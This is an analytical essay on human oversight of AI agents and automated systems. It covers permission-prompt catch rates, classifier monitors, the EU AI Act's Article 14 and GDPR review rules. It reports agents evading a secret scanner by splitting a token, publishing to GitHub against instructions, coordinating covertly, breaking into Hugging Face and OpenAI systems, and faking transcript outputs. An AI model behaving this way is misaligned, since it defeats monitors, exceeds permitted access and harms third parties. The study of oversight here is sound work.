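In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic, this rises to over 40% with experience, which The Decoder puts at roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages.)

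Anthropic attributes the increase in interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns, to experienced users who stop checking each action and step in when they need to. This would be a sensible way to use limited attention, and an interruption does show that someone was watching. But the increase is hard to interpret, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt and so have less need to interrupt. Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. If they contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of them means stepping in slightly less often for the same amount of work.

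On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These questions help only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, so the user still has to watch for actions that it wrongly treats as permitted.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic has also run an experiment that measured a catch rate, which none of these figures does. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

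Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which replaces the permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a human reviewer might add to the classifier. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. This comparison is rough because a user who saw only the commands the classifier passed would see far fewer prompts and might read them differently.

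Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue is a more plausible explanation than ignorance, because people don't forget within an afternoon what a destructive command looks like. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain some of the decline. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had the power to stop the command and could see it on the screen, but had lost some of their self-control.

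The study may underestimate how carefully people work on their own projects, because the testers were paid to code and had none of their own files at risk. On the other hand, the dangerous commands were obvious and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. The study also had no comparison group whose only task was to spot dangerous commands, so it can't distinguish inattention from lack of knowledge early in a session.

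The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial did much better, catching about half of the planted errors. But judging emails was their only task, and two of the 25 verdicts in each queue were wrong. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when manual review looks poor, because auto mode lets Claude Code run longer without interruption. The company's earlier account was more cautious about the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample excludes dangerous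 actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment compares the classifier with an average tester, who is much easier to outperform than a careful reviewer.

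Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the percentage there even if auto mode were no safer.

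### Reading what a monitor flags

Approving actions one at a time can also fail because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. A scanner blocked the model from using an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised both halves and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

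In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but others had already seen the method and later used it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews its whole sequence of actions. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user makes fewer but more serious decisions than if they had to approve every command. But they still have to choose between investigating a warning and getting the work done. OpenAI hasn't published how often users continue or how often they are right.

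OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model could control on its machine, but it timed out before running. Rating this miss by its outcome would make it look less severe than rating it by what the model tried to do.

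### When people noticed

The July post gives no dates for the misbehavior or its discovery, so readers can't tell how quickly anyone responded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, is much more precise about the events before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Many of them exchanged messages through a server that supplied software packages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

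The Medicare case in the table is separate. It concerns OpenAI agents' access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people.

| What the agents did | Date of act | Discovery | Who discovered it | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed limits during internal use of a long-running model | Not given | Not given | OpenAI | Paused access, then restored it several weeks before July 20 |
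| Left messages for one another and reached the internet | From May 12 and May 26 | Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team | None recorded |
| Accessed a Medicare portal | June 18 | Known by August | Known to OpenAI | Told the government on September 10 |
| Probed ports on the research network | By June 27 | June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call staff | Investigated, but let the test continue |
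| Took administrator control of the package server | June 26 | July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders, after an outage | Took the server offline on July 5 and resumed tests on July 7 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 |
| Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Began stopping the tests the same day |

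According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. In May and June, people saw the behavior and didn't stop it. The July failure was different because nobody read the agents' plain-language discussions of what they were doing until after the attack.

### Warnings that people saw

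Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The report doesn't record what the team did with this information. The break-in at Hugging Face happened more than six weeks later.

The June 27 alert at OpenAI resembles the European SOC's port scan alert in that staff correctly traced both to an authorized source. The port scan came from the company's own Nessus server. The activity at OpenAI came from its own ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. But Nessus was doing what its owner had scheduled, whereas OpenAI's staff had found agents using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, which authorization of the test didn't automatically cover.

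The staff's decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time. A hacking test is likely to set off security alerts, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. It also says the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so it's unclear whether they had the authority to decide. Criticism of the decision rests on what the staff had already found that day, not on the later attack.

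Eight days later, the agents' heavy use of the package server caused an outage, and responders discovered an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the server's developer. This response was more thorough than the Irish health service's scans and restarts, but it had a similar gap because it didn't deal with the behavior that had led to the compromise. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

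Tests resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again early the next day. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's staff found the connection by following a different alert. On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained full control of a host machine. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was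 responsible because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

A SOC that measured only its response to the July 19 alert would record a delay of a few hours. The delay was nine days from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data and about eight weeks from the internal team's observation in May.

In the Medicare case, there were delays both before and after OpenAI discovered the access. The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. If OpenAI first knew in August, it took at least six weeks to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. OpenAI's August 26 report on Hugging Face doesn't mention this case.

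Almost everything known about the decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. The company invited two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their agreed period formally began on June 26, but OpenAI's own response was outside their remit throughout, so they could check what the agents had done but not why staff let the test continue.

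### Seventy thousand messages

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board that agents set up on July 8. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Reading 70,000 of these messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours. OpenAI would have needed about five people reading around the clock, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts, to keep up with the board over its first five days.

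Thirty seconds is probably too little time, because the messages were strings of capitals, abbreviations and the agents' invented names, and some of the files were compressed archives. The investigators found even short excerpts hard to understand without a lot of context.

The agents' full transcripts are far longer. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, often with many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) each. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

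This workload explains why nobody could follow the whole attack as it happened, but not why nobody noticed the message board. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. A person could have read 20 of them in ten minutes and seen that agents that were supposed to be isolated were asking one another for help. When one agent found the board, its reasoning began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had reason to look because its staff had seen an earlier board in May and June. However, the new one stored messages differently, so a search for the old format could easily have missed it.

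Before the attack, OpenAI used AI models to monitor agents' reasoning, but mainly when employees used agents for coding. It monitored its research tests this way much less, so people could consult the transcripts afterward, but no one was reviewing them at the time.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't read them all either. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents search and summarize the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators found no case in which the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

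This put the investigators in much the same position as the university analysts, who could check the evidence in an AI-written draft more easily than they could find what it had left out. Wijk and colleagues tested for one kind of omission. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A similar sample could show how often the AI summaries missed something important, but someone would have to read the original transcripts.

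The records may also be unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had replaced a command or its output with a fake. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skillful fakes would be harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the two findings refer to different runs or different logs. A SOC has the same problem when an intruder can alter a machine's log, which is a good reason to compare that log with records kept elsewhere.

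### What the developers changed

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and wants it to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

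The last two changes alter what happens when people are unsure or absent. In June, the test continued because nobody had decided to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty should lead to a pause. A faster alert would have mattered less on June 27, because staff did receive the alert and investigate it.

Even so, the rule depends on what staff count as a false positive. Someone who finds that an alert came from an authorized test might dismiss it, as SOC analysts often do with benign triggers, repeating the June decision. OpenAI is trying to prevent this with a list of behaviors that require escalation whatever their source, including unauthorized coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who may pause a test, which should help if the on-call staff in June were unsure of their authority.

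OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack, and they might still miss the next one. It hasn't reported how many alerts the new system produces or how many are false. If serious misbehavior is rare, most pages will probably be false alarms, and a rule that calls for a pause within 30 minutes will be disruptive to follow. A test with planted incidents could show whether staff still follow the rule after several months.

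Anthropic has moved in the other direction and now asks people to review less. On August 14, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In an update dated October 22, it said the same change would reach most of its other Claude apps the following week. The agent returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Users will therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them will follow signs of trouble. It is not yet known whether users will read these prompts more carefully, because Anthropic's experiment tested a dangerous command among routine ones.

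Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. This advice is easy to follow when a user plans such a change, but harder when an agent makes one unexpectedly while doing something else. In one internal session, an agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs, but auto mode blocked it. A user who expected a routine task would have had no reason to switch to manual approval beforehand.

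The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to check developers' accounts of the worst cases by leading or reviewing the investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

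## Laws that require a human overseer: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how people would supervise their agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some other AI systems, those the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The duty does not apply yet, so nobody knows how well it will work. But we can compare its requirements with how people performed in SOCs and similar settings when they had much the same information and powers.

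### Who must make oversight possible, and who must do it

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the system meets the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

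Article 26(2), not Article 14, requires the deployer to appoint overseers, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. Neither article mentions the overseer's motives or workload, though "support" could include enough time.

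### Which systems the article covers

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including some in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

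The duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for the regulated products. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed both dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for the regulated products.

Even then, most SOC detectors will probably remain outside Article 14. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. A security tool could also be high-risk because Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior, which might include some products that look for disloyal employees.

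Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. None of these rules requires a person to review what the model does. If a company builds a frontier model into a hiring system, Article 14 applies to that system. A programmer who uses an agent to write ordinary software has no duty under Article 14 to read the agent's permission prompts.

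### Five abilities, and what people did with them

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each ability has a rough parallel in the studies of security analysts and AI agents, although none of those studies tested compliance with the Act.

| The overseer must be able to | What a company could show an inspector | What happened in a similar case |
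|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A manual with error rates | Analysts who knew that about 5% of an agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong still missed 46% of the attacks it passed; unaided analysts missed 17% |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the training course | None of the SOC studies tested such a warning |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of the scores | After an explanation of Situ's scores, Navy analysts drew 35 conclusions, 20 of them false |
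| (d) Disregard or override the output | A reject button | Paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | A stop button and a procedure | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on June 27 but let the test continue |

A company could meet any of these requirements on paper while its overseers caught few errors. The last two are the easiest to check, because an inspector can test the buttons. But a working button doesn't show that overseers will recognize when to use it, or that managers will let them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had too much work and too little training,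 and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

Explanations can satisfy clause (c) and still make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written patient cases. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The clause calls for correct interpretation, so a company that takes it seriously would have to test whether people understand the output and can tell when it is wrong.

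Laux and Ruschemeier are most concerned about clause (b). They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to print a notice. The clause addresses only the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls other causes of automation bias, such as workload. They argue that deployers should have a similar duty, because Article 26 requires them to ensure competence and training.

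They also warn that a provider worried about automation bias could overcorrect by displaying doubts about every output. Reviewers might then overturn too many correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. The clause mentions only over-reliance on advice, but SOCs have also suffered when analysts relied on it too little.

Breaking the awareness rule could lead to a substantial fine, but proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision isn't proof that the reviewer was biased, since people also make mistakes without a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention such as very short intervals between decisions. A court would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and in hiring, for example, people may disagree about what a fair selection is.

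Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider must check whether its measures work. Their reading is sensible, but a provider could reply that paragraph 4 requires only that people be "enabled" to oversee the system. The Act requires technical documentation to include the system's expected accuracy and an assessment of the oversight measures needed, but not the overseers' catch rate.

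### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

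The second person adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes. In the phishing trial, informed analysts accepted 54% of the agent's false "malicious" verdicts. If two reviewers each accepted 54% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 29%. But some photographs look alike to everyone, and if the same false matches fooled both reviewers, the figure would stay at 54%. The check would also block some correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejected 12% of them, the two together would block about 23%.

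The word "separately" also does not clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer. Recital 73 adds that an automatic log of the two verifications could be sufficient, but two quick clicks would produce that log. The requirement applies only to matches, so neither person sees anyone the system failed to recognize.

### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside that restriction, which gives organizations a reason to add one for appearance's sake.

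Under official EU guidelines, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement", as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the AEPD, Spain's data-protection authority. If someone routinely applies automatic profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", but *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes it meaningful.

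The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act also replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a system that mostly permits them, subject to safeguards.

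In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the decision before it affects the person. The organization should record the reviewer's role. Automatically freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, so the criteria could apply to fraud analysts whose work closely resembles SOC triage.

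Testing whether a reviewer influences results is better than testing whether a reviewer exists, but it doesn't measure the catch rate. A reviewer who changes 50 decisions has influenced the results, but all 50 might have been correct before the change. The ICO's record of involvement has a similar weakness, since the reasons analysts wrote down at the European SOC were a poor guide to how well they had judged an alert.

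The ICO also says that spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This follows from the legal definition but may encourage superficial review. A team with 40 hours a week for 2,400 decisions can spend one minute on each, or ten minutes on 240 of them. Under the ICO's criteria, checking only 240 leaves the other 2,160 solely automated. The organization would then have to provide safeguards for those decisions, such as information about the decision and a way to contest it. These safeguards might protect people better than a one-minute review, if the people affected used them.

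In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when organizations follow them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, by relying on this oversight, the policies make it seem acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing the faults. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier blame the person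 who was supposed to catch the error.

Green doubts that better training or explanations will solve this. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system.

Several cases the EDPS describes fit his account. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly, partly because managers set volume targets. The suppliers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch unsuitable cancer treatments, but many lacked the time or knowledge to challenge its advice.

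Analysts in the phishing trial caught about half of the planted errors, so the first part of Green's argument is too strong if it means that people catch almost nothing. But the second part can still hold at that rate, because a reviewer who stops half the errors can make a system look safer than it is if everyone assumes the reviewer stops 95%.

Article 14 partly addresses Green's objection. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, have been applied. A provider therefore can't lawfully substitute an overseer for a sound system. The EDPS agrees and adds that a system needing frequent human correction shouldn't be in use. Green's objection is stronger against data-protection law, where adding a reviewer can exempt a decision from the rules on automation.

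Others reply that oversight fails for reasons an organization can fix. The EDPS uses the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues to argue for realistic time limits, clear authority and a workplace where people can override the system without fear. Some evidence suggests that training and procedure matter. Junior analysts who followed a fixed order of checks classified alerts more accurately, and military cadets were less likely than the public to switch to an AI system's wrong answer. Neither result shows that a particular overseer will catch enough errors.

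Overseers' motives may be harder to fix than their skills. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Employees may therefore leave an error uncorrected, even when they notice it, if it benefits their company.

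Green and his critics could agree that oversight should be tested, but they would disagree about what should happen if it hasn't been. Green would not allow the agency to use the system. Under Article 14, a deployer could probably start using it with documented measures and a trained overseer, even if nobody knows what share of the system's errors the overseer catches.

### Testing the overseer

The most detailed official proposal for such tests is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026). It suggests that EU institutions regularly insert artificial anomalies into reviewers' work, provided this harms neither the reviewers' performance nor the people affected, and record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It also suggests that institutions track the error detection rate (the catch rate), periodically test reviewers without the system's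 help, and independently sample past decisions with both positive and negative outcomes.

Together, these tests would provide most of what the SOC record lacks, including a catch rate and a comparison with unaided reviewers. Sampling both kinds of outcome could reveal attacks, or eligible applicants, that both the system and the reviewer missed. The checklist also calls for analyzing every override, which could show how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

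A test with more planted errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If the true rate is half, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way with 20 planted errors and about ten points with 100. If one case in 200 were planted, ten reviewers who each handle 100 cases a day would see 100 planted errors in 20 working days, and they would have little reason to expect one in any particular case.

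Other items on the checklist would change how reviewers work. Reviewers should have a maximum workload and no other tasks while reviewing, which rules out having programmers approve an agent's commands while trying to finish their own work. For high-stakes decisions, more than one person should review independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. The checklist sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an institution could tick the box for measuring error detection even if its reviewers caught only one error in ten.

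A stronger requirement could come through harmonized standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier, writing while the standards were still in development, proposed that they refer to current research on automation bias. A standard that requires tests with planted errors would give most providers a practical reason to run them, but a provider could follow a standard that requires only a warning and a stop button without learning whether people notice the system's mistakes.

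## Where a SOC differs from oversight of a frontier model

Planted errors can measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes in a SOC or at an AI company, but a result from one setting is a guide to the other only as far as the two jobs are alike. The jobs differ in what the reviewer judges, what evidence is available, how common errors are and how much time people have to respond.

### What the reviewer judges, and who supplies the evidence

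A SOC detector classifies outside events and can be wrong, but it has no part in the attack. When an AI agent reports on its own work, reviewers are assessing the same agent that wrote the report. An agent that misunderstood its task will usually describe the result as if it had understood, so errors in the work and in the report tend to occur together. This makes frontier oversight harder. The university SOC's agent was an intermediate case, since it judged other people's traffic but analysts also had to judge how well it had searched.

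An analyst who doubts a detector can check firewall logs or the asset database, which the detector doesn't write. Overseeing an agent can be harder, because the overseer may have only the agent's summary, the tests it wrote and logs it was able to alter. But a developer can record every action on a separate machine and can often read the model's written reasoning, whereas a SOC rarely sees an intruder's plans. With those records and time to read them, an overseer could have better evidence than an analyst usually gets.

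### Checking a malware verdict and checking a code change

Suppose a classifier labels a file on an accountant's laptop malicious. The analyst opens the firewall logs and finds that the laptop has contacted one unfamiliar server every minute since the file ran, and that no other machine in the company ever has. Accounting software rarely does this, and the classifier had no influence on the log, so the log is good evidence that the label is correct. A log without such traffic would be weaker evidence that the file is harmless, because malware can wait before contacting a server, as the 3CX code did for seven days.

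In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call an investigation that restates the alert and finds nothing new "alert parroting". The team, at Amazon Web Services, staged 794 cases in cloud accounts and had security engineers list what a good investigation should discover. Their AI agent recognized 97.1% of the attacks but found only 41.9% of the listed evidence that went beyond the alert. Independent logs help only if they cover the activity in question. In cases about malicious files, the agent rejected fewer than half of the false alarms, which the team attributes to limited records of activity on individual machines.

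Suppose a coding agent changes 3,000 lines of a payroll program so that managers can export records. It reports that it kept the existing permission checks and wrote 60 tests, all of which pass. But one route to the records has no permission check. The agent overlooked this, so its summary doesn't mention it. The tests don't cover that route either, because an agent that had thought to test it would probably have added the check. The summary and the tests agree, but they would look the same whether or not the agent had made this mistake.

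Suppose 5% of such changes contain a flaw of this kind, and sound changes always pass their tests. If the agent's own tests miss 90% of these flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 4.5%. If a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's code writes tests that miss 40%, a clean result lowers it to 2.1%. These percentages are invented, but the colleague's tests are better evidence whenever they are less likely to miss what the agent overlooked.

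The code reviewer has one advantage over the analyst, who can see the laptop's past activity only where something recorded it. The reviewer can read and run the whole code change, but reading it at ten lines a minute would take five hours. A reviewer with only half an hour might do better to set the summary aside, list every route to the payroll records and try each one as a user who lacks permission.

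### How often errors occur, and whether anyone learns of them

Serious misconduct by frontier agents seems to be about as rare as real attacks among SOC alerts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its agents' internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, many during deliberate tests. No real session triggered the highest level. The count leaves out anything the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but employees may also have missed some misconduct.

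People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of positive images in the ordinary work at 20% but varied the share among images that came with feedback. People missed fewer positives when the feedback images were evenly split between positive and negative. Rarity makes oversight hard both in a SOC and for a frontier model. Planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them might keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance.

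Frontier reviewers are more likely than SOC analysts to learn later about some kinds of error. A SOC seldom reopens a closed ticket, but faulty software often fails in use, so developers discover many ordinary mistakes. Developers can also put a model back in the same situation to see whether it repeats an action, which no SOC can do with an intruder. However, a concealed act that leaves the software working may never be discovered.

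Seeing the correct answers can reveal errors in a review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex surgical cases. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.6% the other way. Without the expert answers, their excess approval would have gone uncorrected.

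### Work the reviewer could not do, and agents that notice a check

Most SOC analysts could investigate an alert by hand if they had time. Overseers of frontier models have a harder job because they increasingly face work they could not have done themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had little confidence, including 76 that the model got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people considerably when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. Participants who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern, so dividing up the work may help.

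Intruders change their behavior when someone is reviewing it, and a frontier agent can too, but a detector doesn't. The OpenAI model that split an access token in two, for example, had identified a scanner and found a way around it. This ability also makes oversight harder and weakens tests of the agent, because an agent that behaves well in a test it can recognize may not behave well elsewhere. It affects tests of the human reviewer less, since someone other than the agent can write the planted errors. SOCs' experience with attackers is a better guide here than their experience with detectors, and it supports using unannounced checks and keeping logs where the agent can't reach them.

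### Speed and actions that can't be undone

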